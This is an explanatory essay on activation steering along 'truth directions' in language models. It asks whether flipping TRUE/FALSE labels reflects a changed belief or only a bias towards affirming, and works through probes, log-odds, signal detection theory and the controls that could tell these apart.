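# Whether truth-direction steering changes what a language model believes or only its tendency to affirm

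## Truth directions and how steering uses them

Truth-direction steering changes a language model's output by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers run true and false statements through the model and look for a direction in its activations that separates the two groups. They then add a vector in that direction to the activations while the model processes a new statement. A model that would have labelled a false statement FALSE may now label it TRUE.

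Truth-direction steering grew out of attempts to make models more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used a version of it to raise the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a small open model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a benchmark of misleading questions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, steered in both directions, getting models to label simple false statements as true and true ones as false. Such flips are easier to produce than to interpret, and much of the difficulty comes from how steering works.

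### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector already there, so each position holds a running sum of the layers' contributions so far, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen from those probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this conversion in detail.

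An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Many papers call it a "hidden state" or "representation". The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows the common Llama design, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, each a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

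Attention in these models lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada", the activation on "Chicago" therefore cannot reflect the country, which comes later. The activation on "Canada", or on the full stop after it, is the first that could represent the sentence as false.

Marks and Tegmark located the relevant activations by swapping them between runs. They saved LLaMA-2-13B's activations on a true sentence about Toronto, then put them, one at a time, into a run on the same sentence with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", and recorded how far each swap moved the output towards TRUE. Some of the activations that mattered were on the name of the city, and others already encoded the answer word. A third group, between these two, was on the statement's last word and full stop, and they looked for a representation of truth there.

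### From a probe to a direction

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from activations. To train one, Marks and Tegmark fill a template like "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries, run each sentence through the model, save the activation on the full stop at a chosen layer, and label it "true" or "false". The probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and a statement's score is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their weights. Training on 80% of the statements adjusts the weights until true statements score high and false ones low, and the remaining 20% are used to test the probe.

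Li and colleagues did much the same with 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They trained a separate probe for every attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention block) of LLaMA-7B. Many did no better than guessing, while the best classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. Later work often reports AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

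A high score means that the activations contain something that correlates with truth in the test sentences, which may not be truth itself. In the city sentences of Marks and Tegmark, a statement's truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its wording, so a probe trained on those sentences alone could score well by detecting plausible text. For the negated versions ("is not in"), the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country even after "The city of Paris is not in". Training on both sets together makes it harder for a probe to score well by detecting plausibility alone.

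There is also a way to find a direction that needs no training at all. Take the average activation over the true statements, μ⁺, and the average over the false statements, μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The direction θ is the difference in means, which some papers call the mass-mean direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then θ = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), and adding θ to the false average gives the true average. The activations for a particular false statement differ from the false average, so adding θ to them does not give the true average.

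The difference in means and a trained probe usually point in different directions. A probe only has to separate true statements from false ones, and it does this better by discounting features that vary widely among the true statements themselves, even when the two groups' averages on those features are far apart. The difference in means ignores that spread. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested directions ranging from a spread-adjusted probe to the plain difference in means in three models. For truthfulness and for sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did, at an equal disturbance to unrelated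 text.

A direction can detect truth very well but be poor at changing a model's answers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found this pattern for deception and high-stakes situations but the reverse for sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim), perhaps because of what the sycophancy data looked like. Still, detecting truth well is not enough to show that a vector controls what a model takes to be true.

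### The steering step

Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αθ

and lets the model carry on from there. The later layers process h′ as they would have processed h. The model's weights, the fixed numbers it acquired in training, stay as they were, so the intervention leaves no trace once the run is over. A researcher has to choose the strength α, the layer, and the tokens that receive the vector.

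The strength α sets the size and sign of the push. A positive α moves activations towards those of true statements, a negative α moves them towards those of false ones, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The units differ between papers, so the same α may represent very different pushes. Marks and Tegmark scale θ so that adding it once raises the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. Bajwa and Poesio follow them, so their α = 1 is also one full gap between the classes. Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations, and Sadeghi and Becker measure it as a fraction of the activation's length.

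Too large an α degrades the output. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, limited the strengths they used because larger ones made the text worse. When Bajwa and Poesio steered with a sycophancy vector on arithmetic prompts, the replies' coherence rating fell from 9.21 at α = 0.5 to 1.00 at α = 2, on a scale of 1 to 10. When the output is that incoherent, a changed answer is weak evidence about anything. Sadeghi and Becker address this by measuring how much steering along each direction changes next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and they compare directions only at strengths that change those predictions equally.

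An early layer is a poor choice for steering because the activation on the full stop may not yet contain anything about the sentence as a whole. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate in the early-middle layers, and later for more complicated sentences. In the last layers, little of the network remains to respond to the change, and the activation at the final position already mostly encodes the answer word. Most researchers therefore steer somewhere in between. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and got the largest effects around layer 13. The best layer for reading a property can be the wrong place to change it. For high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 20 of 32 for their probe and layers 6 to 10 for steering.

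### One statement or every token

The choice of token position matters most for interpretation. Marks and Tegmark add θ only on the last word and full stop of the statement being judged. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues use prompts that present a premise and label it "correct" or "incorrect", and they shift only that label and the full stop after it. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every position after the user's prompt, including each new token the model generates. One of the two options in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers the prompt as well.

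For example, suppose a prompt ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The model computes its answer at the colon. If the researcher adds θ only at "Canada" and the full stop after it, the answer can change only if attention in later layers carries information from those positions to the colon. Any worked examples earlier in the prompt keep their original activations.

If the researcher adds θ at every token, the colon gets it too. The vector then becomes part of the sum that the model converts into word probabilities, so it may raise the probability of TRUE there without using any information about Chicago, and it could do the same for any statement. A flip under every-token steering might therefore reflect only a general push towards assent. Steering only the statement's tokens makes that explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, since what attention carries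 from the full stop to the colon might itself be only such a push.

Bajwa and Poesio used both arrangements on the same model. To test the model's judgment of a conversation, they steered only the tokens of that conversation and measured the probabilities of YES and NO. To test behaviour, they steered every token of the prompt and the reply. With the high-stakes vector at α = 2, on conversations unlike those in the training data, the judgment moved by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. The rating of the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. The two tests also differ in task, so token position may not explain the difference in results, but a result from one arrangement clearly cannot substitute for a result from the other.

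### Measuring a flip

The word a model outputs is a crude measure of steering's effect, because a large shift in the probabilities may leave the word unchanged while a tiny one may change it. Researchers often use log-odds instead, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. Suppose that before steering the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.10 and FALSE 0.80, with the rest on other tokens. The log-odds of TRUE are ln(0.10/0.80) = −2.08. After steering, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, so the log-odds are ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69, a shift of 2.77. Log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally likely, so the change from negative to positive means that TRUE is now more likely than FALSE.

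Log-odds make shifts comparable across statements. A shift of 2.77 multiplies the ratio of TRUE to FALSE by 16, wherever that ratio starts. Here it went from 1:8 to 2:1. If the model already favoured TRUE by 8:1, the same shift would give 128:1, but the probabilities would barely change because TRUE was already near its maximum. A uniform push towards the word TRUE would therefore add the same amount to the log-odds of every statement while changing their probabilities by very different amounts. Marks and Tegmark use log-odds for their swaps between Toronto and Chicago, but for steering they start from the plain difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), which in the example above goes from −0.70 to +0.30. They average this difference over many statements and divide the change that steering causes by the ordinary gap between true and false statements. They call the result the normalized indirect effect.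 It is 0 if steering does nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

A model receives two worked examples, one that places Tokyo in Japan with the label TRUE and one that places Hanoi in Poland with the label FALSE. The prompt then ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and the model answers FALSE. When a researcher runs the same prompt again and adds the truth direction θ to the activations at "Canada" and the full stop, the model answers TRUE, although its weights have not changed. During this run, the model may be computing as though Chicago were in Canada, in which case it would give the Canadian dollar if asked next about the local currency. Or it may still treat Chicago as a city in the United States and only have become more likely to output TRUE. The answer would be TRUE in either case, so it doesn't show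 which of these has happened.

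## What a changed belief would be, and what each rival explanation predicts

Steering can change a model's belief about Chicago only if something in the model already counted as a belief about Chicago. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe what would count in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model combines with other information to produce its output.

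Sceptics object that language models only predict the next word and so believe nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's objective does not determine how the system achieves it. Humans are partly the product of a process that maximizes reproductive success, yet they track the truth about many things. This shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there may be no representation in a model that meets their criteria, in which case they see little use in attributing beliefs to the model.

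### Four criteria for a belief representation

The four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

A representation is accurate if what researchers decode from it is mostly right on matters where they expect the model to know the answer. True beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and a representation that is wrong about simple facts could not do that. But the test needs settled facts, and on those, truth can coincide with other properties that a probe might track instead, such as plausible wording or being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had already seen probes fail in this way. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on statements without negations, like "Penguins can fly". Once the test included negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between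 40% and 60%, even for probes trained partly on other negations.

Coherence requires the representation to be consistent with the logical relations between statements. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value, and a statement and its negation should get opposite ones. The same decoding method should also work on combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If the representation comes in degrees, those degrees should behave like probabilities, so the values for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Coherence alone is a weak requirement because many things other than belief satisfy it. For example, a direction that tracks what most Westerners believe would pass much the same tests.

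Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects. For example, a direction found with sentences about cities should also work for sentences about numbers. This criterion is partly for the researcher's benefit, because a representation that changed form with every topic would be hard to find or measure. Marks and Tegmark found different directions for statements about cities and for their negations, which Herrmann and Levinstein take as weak evidence against uniformity.

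The last criterion, use, requires the representation to play "a role appropriate for belief" in producing the model's output. Steering bears mostly on this criterion, because a probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a clear case of this in the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, which had not yet had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes separated true from false perfectly, yet both models answered "False" almost every time. Even the models' slight leanings towards "True" or "False" matched the truth only weakly in OLMo 2 and tended to be the reverse of it in Apertus.

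None of the criteria requires a belief to last. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model can update its beliefs from a prompt and lose the update when the run ends. A state that steering creates for a single run could therefore still be a belief.

### Whether a flipped label shows use

Suppose a researcher steers along a truth direction and the model's true/false labels flip. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as evidence that the model uses the representation, with good reason. Changing the output by intervening on the representation is better evidence than a correlation. The prompt also asks the model to judge truth, so a representation of truth should drive the answer. Researchers accept a very similar test for grammar. After the word "People", a model predicts "are" rather than "is". If editing the representation of "People" from plural to singular makes the model predict "is", that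 is good evidence that the model uses the representation for grammatical number.

The comparison with grammar also shows why relying on the label is a mistake. A representation of grammatical number has an obvious use in that sentence, and the test checks whether the model uses it that way. A belief has many uses, and how a model uses one depends on what else it is doing. Truthful and deceptive systems, for example, would both do better with true beliefs but would produce quite different outputs, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. They concede that no comprehensive test of use exists for belief.

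Their two hypothetical examples of use involve recommendations rather than labels. In one, a person is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The unsteered model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model recommends the newspaper. In the other, two similar record players cost $50 and $75, and the buyer wants to save money. After the same kind of push on "75 is bigger than 50", the model recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper". These examples show what the criterion is meant to detect, since a general push towards the word FALSE would not explain why the model picked the newspaper.

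A flipped label could reflect either a changed belief or a stronger tendency to affirm. If steering makes a model more likely to output TRUE, its accuracy on false statements falls, just as it would if the model had acquired false beliefs. The flip therefore satisfies "use" only in a weak sense, because it shows that the direction affects the answer but not whether it does so in the way a belief would. The absence of a flip doesn't settle the question either, since Laubrock's two base models represented the truth of negated statements without using it in their answers. To show use in the fuller sense, researchers have to look at outputs other than the label of the steered statement.

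### Five things that steering could change

A model might label "Paris is in Italy" FALSE before steering and TRUE after it. At least five changes could cause this switch or contribute to it.

Steering may have changed the content of one belief. If so, the model treats Paris as an Italian city for the length of the run, and its answers about the country's capital or Paris's neighbours change to match.

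Steering may instead have made the model more inclined to judge any statement true. Its verdicts on "Paris is in Italy", "Paris is in Brazil" and "Seven is less than two" would then all move towards true. This would not be a change in what the model believes about Paris in particular, just as a teacher who starts to mark more leniently passes more answers without changing their mind about any fact.

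Alternatively, steering may change the model's answer while the model still judges the statement false. An answer bias raises the probability of TRUE, "yes", or whichever affirmative token the prompt uses, regardless of what that word means in the prompt.

Steering might also make the model more likely to agree with the user. If the user had said that Paris is in Italy, or that it isn't, the model would endorse that view. Even when the prompt contains no explicit opinion, the model may treat the statement it is asked to judge as the user's claim.

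Finally, steering may have made the model more confident in whichever answer it already favored. A model that firmly rejects "Paris is in Italy" would then reject it more firmly, so increased confidence is unlikely to explain this flip. This explanation matters more for borderline answers and for steering that makes a model sound surer.

The five can occur together. A vector might raise the probability of the word TRUE and also, to a lesser extent, make the model treat Paris as Italian.

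### A simple model of the answer

A formula makes the differences easier to see. It is an illustration only, much simpler than what goes on in a language model:

log-odds of "true" for statement s = a · b(s) + c

Here b(s) is how strongly the model's information favours the statement s, positive if the information supports it and negative if it counts against it. The coefficient a is how strongly the answer responds to that information, and c is the same for every statement. In a coherent model, negating a statement reverses the sign of b.

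In this example with invented numbers, a starts at 1 and c at 0, while b starts at 3 for "Paris is in France" and −2 for "Paris is in Italy". Their negations then get −3 and 2. The table below gives the log-odds before steering and after three kinds of change.

| Statement | Before | Belief: Paris is now in Italy | Bias: c rises by 5 | Confidence: a doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 3 | −2 | 8 | 6 |
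| Paris is in Italy | −2 | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| Paris is not in France | −3 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 2 | −3 | 7 | 4 |

A changed belief alters b for all four statements together, raising it for two and lowering it for two. A bias raises all four values by the same amount. Higher confidence moves each value further from zero without changing its sign.

For the statements that were false to begin with (the second and third rows), a changed belief and a bias predict the same flips with the same log-odds. The predictions differ only for the statements that were true, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Italy". Adding the truth direction to false statements and finding that they flip to TRUE therefore cannot show which explanation is right, however large the effect. Subtracting the direction from true statements doesn't help, because a bias towards FALSE would also lower their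 log-odds.

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should also add up to 1. They still do in the belief column, but not in the bias column, where log-odds of 8 and 2 correspond to probabilities of over 0.99 for "Paris is in France" and 0.88 for "Paris is not in France". No consistent set of beliefs about Paris would give that total of nearly 1.9.

Two of the five effects have no column. If steering makes the model judge every statement truer, it adds some amount k to every b(s). The log-odds become a · b(s) + (a · k + c), which is the original formula with a larger constant. An ordinary true/false prompt therefore can't distinguish a general shift in verdicts from a preference for the word TRUE. A stronger tendency to agree with the user also changes c, raising it when the user endorses the statement and lowering it when the user rejects it.

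A change in confidence, a, can flip an answer if c is not zero. Suppose a = 1, b(s) = 1 and c = −2. The model's information mildly supports the statement, but its bias brings the log-odds to −1, so it answers FALSE. Raising a to 3 gives log-odds of 3 − 2 = 1, and the answer becomes TRUE, as the information supported all along. Lowering a can flip an answer against the information. With a = 1, b(s) = −2 and c = 1, the log-odds are −1, but cutting a to a quarter raises them to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. A vector that only weakened the model's grasp of the statement could therefore make a model that leans towards TRUE accept a falsehood.

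### Criterion and sensitivity

Psychologists have a standard way to separate a judge's bias from the judge's ability to tell things apart, called signal detection theory. For truth judgments, the hit rate H is the share of true statements that the model labels TRUE. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of false statements that it labels TRUE. From these come two numbers:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

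criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Sensitivity measures how well the model separates true statements from false ones. The criterion measures how much evidence the model needs before it answers TRUE, and is negative for a model that says TRUE readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas for a model's decisions about when to act. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses them for refusals, where refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm.

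Suppose a model labels 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones TRUE. Its sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2 and its criterion is 0. After steering, the figures are 98% and 50%. The sensitivity is still 2 − 0 = 2, but the criterion has fallen to −1. The model separates true statements from false ones as well as before and is more likely to label either kind TRUE, so the increase in false statements labeled TRUE need not mean that it has new false beliefs.

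In the simple model, raising c lowers the criterion. Sensitivity depends on how far apart the values of a · b(s) are for true and false statements, relative to the spread within each group. Dong and colleagues use a fixed rule to give each question an evidence score, ΔU. They then fit the log-odds of "Yes" as a(ΔU − τ), where τ is the score at which the language model is equally likely to say "Yes" or "No". This expands to a · ΔU − a · τ, which has the same form as the simple model, with ΔU in place of b(s) and −a · τ in place of c. The threshold τ is therefore −c/a, so a given bias moves the threshold further in a language model whose answers respond weakly to the evidence.

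Whether greater confidence counts as greater sensitivity depends on the measure. Doubling a doubles every a · b(s) and leaves their order unchanged, so a measure based on order, such as AUROC, does not change. But if the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, the hit rate for the four Paris statements rises from 92% to 99% and the false-alarm rate falls from 8% to 1%. The d′ calculated from those rates rises from 2.8 to 4.6, although doubling a adds no information. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) avoids this problem for trivia questions by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to fixed right and wrong answers. This requires no sampling, so the randomness setting does not affect the sensitivity estimate.

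Laubrock calculates sensitivity from the order of the log-odds and points out that a bias cannot reverse that order, because it moves every item alike. If steering left "Paris is in Italy" with higher log-odds than "Paris is in France", a shift in c alone could not explain the reversal, but the reversal would not establish a changed belief. The Apertus base model put negated statements in the wrong order without any steering. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on simple city statements to the negated ones, the probe also got them backwards, apparently because its direction encoded whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Researchers should therefore check that a model handles negations correctly before using them to interpret steering.

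There is direct evidence that steering can shift the criterion with little change in sensitivity. Dong and colleagues trained a probe on models' own Yes/No answers about whether to use a tool, then added its direction while the models decided whether to call a tool in a different benchmark. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of cases with a tool call rose from 37% to 55% and the criterion fell from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy dropped by about three percentage points. Sensitivity (d′) stayed stable partly because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value. The effect also varied across models. Eleven of sixteen moved significantly towards calling a tool, but only four of the eleven passed both controls for unrelated directions.

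Dong and colleagues made a more informative comparison on benchmarks with a fixed answer word. They replaced the steering vector with a constant added to that word's score. They chose the sign and strength of both the vector and the constant on fifty labelled examples, and the constant did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Their vector came from Yes/No answers rather than true and false statements, so a truth direction could behave differently. Still, the effect of a steering vector can be little more than a change in c.

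### Steering as a shifted prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering as a change of belief, and their equations describe a constant shift. They start from Bayes' rule in log-odds form, in which a model's log-odds for a concept after reading a prompt are its log-odds before the prompt (the prior) plus the weight of the evidence in the prompt. On this account, worked examples in the prompt add evidence, and steering changes the prior.

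The derivation assumes that the model represents the concept along a direction d and that a linear classifier can read the concept's log-odds from an activation v. Write the classifier as w · v plus a constant, with w pointing along d. Adding m · d to v, where m is the strength, changes the log-odds by m · (w · d), and v does not appear in that term. The shift is the same for every input and proportional to m. With N worked examples in the prompt, the full formula is

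log-odds of the concept = k · m + prior + γN^(1−α)

where k is how much one unit of steering adds, γ scales the evidence from the examples, and α makes each further example count for less.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of in-character answers, then asked whether a given statement was something it would say, and varied the steering strength. They fitted the four unknown numbers to averages over 100 sets of examples, then predicted the results for held-out steering strengths. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's average probabilities. The pattern did not hold for strong vectors, where Llama's answers drifted to 50/50 even after long runs of examples. The simple model produces this result when a and c both shrink towards zero.

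These results show that the vector pushed the model towards a persona, not just towards the word "Yes". "Yes" was the in-character answer to half of the questions and "No" to the other half. If the two halves are otherwise alike, a vector that only favoured "Yes" would help on one half as much as it hurt on the other at the point where the average reaches 50%, so strengthening it would not change the number of examples needed to reach that point. In the experiments, that number fell as the vector grew stronger.

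But a persona is not a fact about the world, and the formula gives a less favorable result when the concept is "this statement is true". Steering then adds the same amount to the log-odds of every statement, so the log-odds of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both rise. This matches the bias column of the table above. Taken literally, the account implies that truth steering is a change in c.

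A prior is arguably still a belief. Laubrock's experiments on judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text show why this view is reasonable. Someone told that 80% of the texts are AI-written should say "AI" more readily about every text than someone told 20%. For an ideal judge, the log-odds of "AI" are higher by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77 for every text. This judge's belief is well founded, and it appears only as a shift in the criterion. Similarly, a model that believed most statements in a quiz were true could reasonably rate each one higher, including negations.

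That would be a belief about the quiz, though, not about Paris. If the question is whether the model now believes Paris is in Italy, a raised prior for statements in general is a bias, even when it is a sensible one. But a raised prior for the single proposition that Paris is in Italy is more or less what believing it more strongly means. So to tell whether a raised prior is a bias or a stronger belief, we need to know which propositions it covers.

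Real models also shift less evenly than an ideal judge. When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, six base models moved by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount, though each moved by nearly the same amount for every text. After being trained as assistants, five of the six moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, and the size of the shift varied considerably from text to text. Uneven shifts after steering therefore don't suffice to show that a particular belief has changed, and the direction of the shifts is better evidence.

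### Why the answer depends on where the vector is added

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues has no term for token position, but position determines which propositions the added constant applies to.

A vector added at the colon of "Paris is in Italy. This statement is:" can raise the probability of TRUE whatever the statement says, so it can bias the answer without changing what the model believes about Paris. Laubrock steered at this answer position with negated city statements. The answers moved in the expected direction in two fine-tuned models, by 0.36 and 1.07 in log-odds, but did not move reliably in their base versions. Laubrock treats the result as a consistency check. It suggests that the fine-tuned models' answers depend on the truth direction at that position, but it does not show what the models believe about any city.

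If the researcher adds the vector only on the words "Paris is in Italy" and the full stop, it applies to one proposition, and the model processes every later sentence without it. If the model then answers that Paris and Rome are in the same country, the vector has worked like a premise from which the model has drawn a conclusion. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues used a similar setup, in which they shifted the label of a premise and measured the effect on a later statement.

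To test for a changed belief, the researcher has to steer the tokens of one statement, keep the vector there, and measure the model's judgments of the other statements in the same run. Suppose the researcher instead does four separate runs, one for each Paris statement, each time steering the tokens of the statement being judged. The model may judge all four TRUE. This result looks like the bias column, but each run could equally contain a coherent change of belief, with Paris in Italy in one run and in France in another.

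### Four controls and what they predict

The simplest control is to test the negation. If steering has made the model believe "Paris is in Italy", the model must also have become less likely to label "Paris is not in Italy" TRUE.

Reversing the answer code can distinguish a general shift in verdicts from a preference for the word TRUE, which negation cannot do because both effects raise the log-odds of TRUE for every statement. Under the reversed code, the model is told to answer FALSE if a statement is true and TRUE if it is false. Suppose steering raised the log-odds of TRUE for "Paris is in Italy" from −2 to 3 under the normal code. If the model's verdict changed, the reversed code should give −3. If the verdict stayed at −2 and a preference for the word added 5, the reversed code should give 2 + 5 = 7. Half the difference between the two results (normal minus reversed) is the verdict,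 and half their sum is the preference for the word. Randomizing the code from prompt to prompt serves the same purpose.

Dong and colleagues made a similar separation by rewording their questions so that "No" became the answer in favour of acting, as in "Is using the tool a mistake?" Most of the 16 models they tested had looked reluctant to act. In four, the reluctance was almost entirely a preference for the word "No". The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers removed that preference.

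To test for agreement with the user, the researcher runs the same statement with a user who endorses it and with a user who rejects it, which is called dual-stance testing. A stronger tendency to agree should push the model toward affirming the statement in the first version and denying it in the second. The other four effects do not depend on the user's opinion in this way.

The most demanding control uses statements whose truth depends on the steered statement. If Paris is in Italy, "Paris and Rome are in the same country" must be true and "Paris and Lyon are in the same country" must be false. Neither sentence contains a negation or repeats the steered one, so the model has to use the locations of Rome and Lyon. A model whose verdict changed only on the steered sentence could pass the negation test by handling "not" correctly and still fail this one.

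The table shows what each effect predicts if it is the only effect steering has on the model. For the changed belief, the vector is applied only to "Paris is in Italy". For the other effects, the table assumes that the vector's push also reaches the answer to whichever statement the researcher tests. If it does not, that answer stays the same, which a changed belief does not predict either. "Rises" and "falls" refer to the log-odds that the model judges the statement true.

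| Effect of steering | Negated statement: "Paris is not in Italy" | Reversed answer codes | Opposite user stances | Entailed ("Paris and Rome…") against contradicted ("Paris and Lyon…") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief changes | Falls | Model switches to the word that now stands for "true" | Same direction for both users | Entailed rises, contradicted falls |
| Every statement is judged truer | Rises | Model switches to the word that now stands for "true" | Same direction for both users | Both rise |
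| The word "true" is favoured | Rises under the normal code | Model keeps to the word TRUE, which now stands for "false" | Same direction for both users | Both rise under the normal code |
| Agreement with the user rises | Rises if the user asserts it, falls if the user denies it | Model uses whichever word endorses the user's claim | Opposite directions for the two users | Each rises only if the user asserts it |
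| Confidence rises | Rises, because the model already judged it true | Model's existing verdict gets stronger under either code | Existing verdict gets stronger for both users | Entailed falls, contradicted rises |

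## Experiments that flip the labels "true" and "false"

The claim that a truth direction controls what a model takes to be true relies heavily on work by Marks and Tegmark, who describe their steering as causing a model "to treat false statements as true and vice versa". They measured only the probabilities of the words TRUE and FALSE after a statement. Whether this measurement supports their description depends largely on where they added the vector and what they made it from.

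### Finding the place to steer

Marks and Tegmark chose where to intervene by activation patching, swapping activations between the Toronto and Chicago sentences. Three groups of activations mattered, which they labelled (a), (b) and (c). Group (a), over the city's name, probably encoded which city it was. Group (b) lay over the last word of the statement and its full stop. Group (c), at the end of the prompt, already held the answer. When Marks and Tegmark converted these activations directly into word probabilities, the top candidates were words like "true", "True" and "TRUE".

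Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that group (b) stored the statement's truth, because it affected the label and its position suggested that it summarized the whole statement. Patching can't confirm this, because a copied activation includes everything the model computed about the Toronto sentence at that point. The label could change because the activation encodes that the sentence is true, that the city and the country are associated, or that the city is Canadian. To test the hypothesis, they needed to change one property of the activation and leave the rest alone.

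The evidence for this location is also weaker in the largest model they studied, LLaMA-2-70B. That model showed the summarizing pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary, which they used to test steering.

### The steering experiment

For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark took their vectors from the full stop at layer 15, the last layer of group (b). They presented the training statements alone, without worked examples or the words "This statement is:". One training set contained the city sentences, another also included their negations, and others contained number comparisons.

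The test prompt covered a different topic, Spanish vocabulary. It labelled "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" FALSE and "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" TRUE, then gave a new Spanish statement for the model to label. Marks and Tegmark added the vector to the new statement's group (b) activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true.

They scored the result with the normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), with PD⁺ for true statements and PD⁻ for false ones, and let an asterisk mark the steered runs. Then

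NIE, false to true = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

NIE, true to false = (PD⁺* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺)

If true statements averaged 0.80 and false ones −0.70, and steering raised the false ones to 0.575, the NIE would be 1.275/1.5 = 0.85. An NIE of 1 means that steered false statements score the same as true ones on average. Because the NIE measures an average shift, it can't be read as the share of answers that flipped. An NIE of 0.85 could mean that every statement moved 85% of the way, or that 85% moved all the way and the rest didn't move.

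The table gives results for vectors found by logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, and by the difference in means. Each cell shows the NIE for false to true, then for true to false.

| Training text | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
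| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

For the 13B model, the difference in means gave the best result, 0.85 and 0.97, when computed from statements about cities and their negations. Logistic regression reached 0.33 and 0.52 with the same training set, and 0.13 and 0.19 with the city statements alone. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

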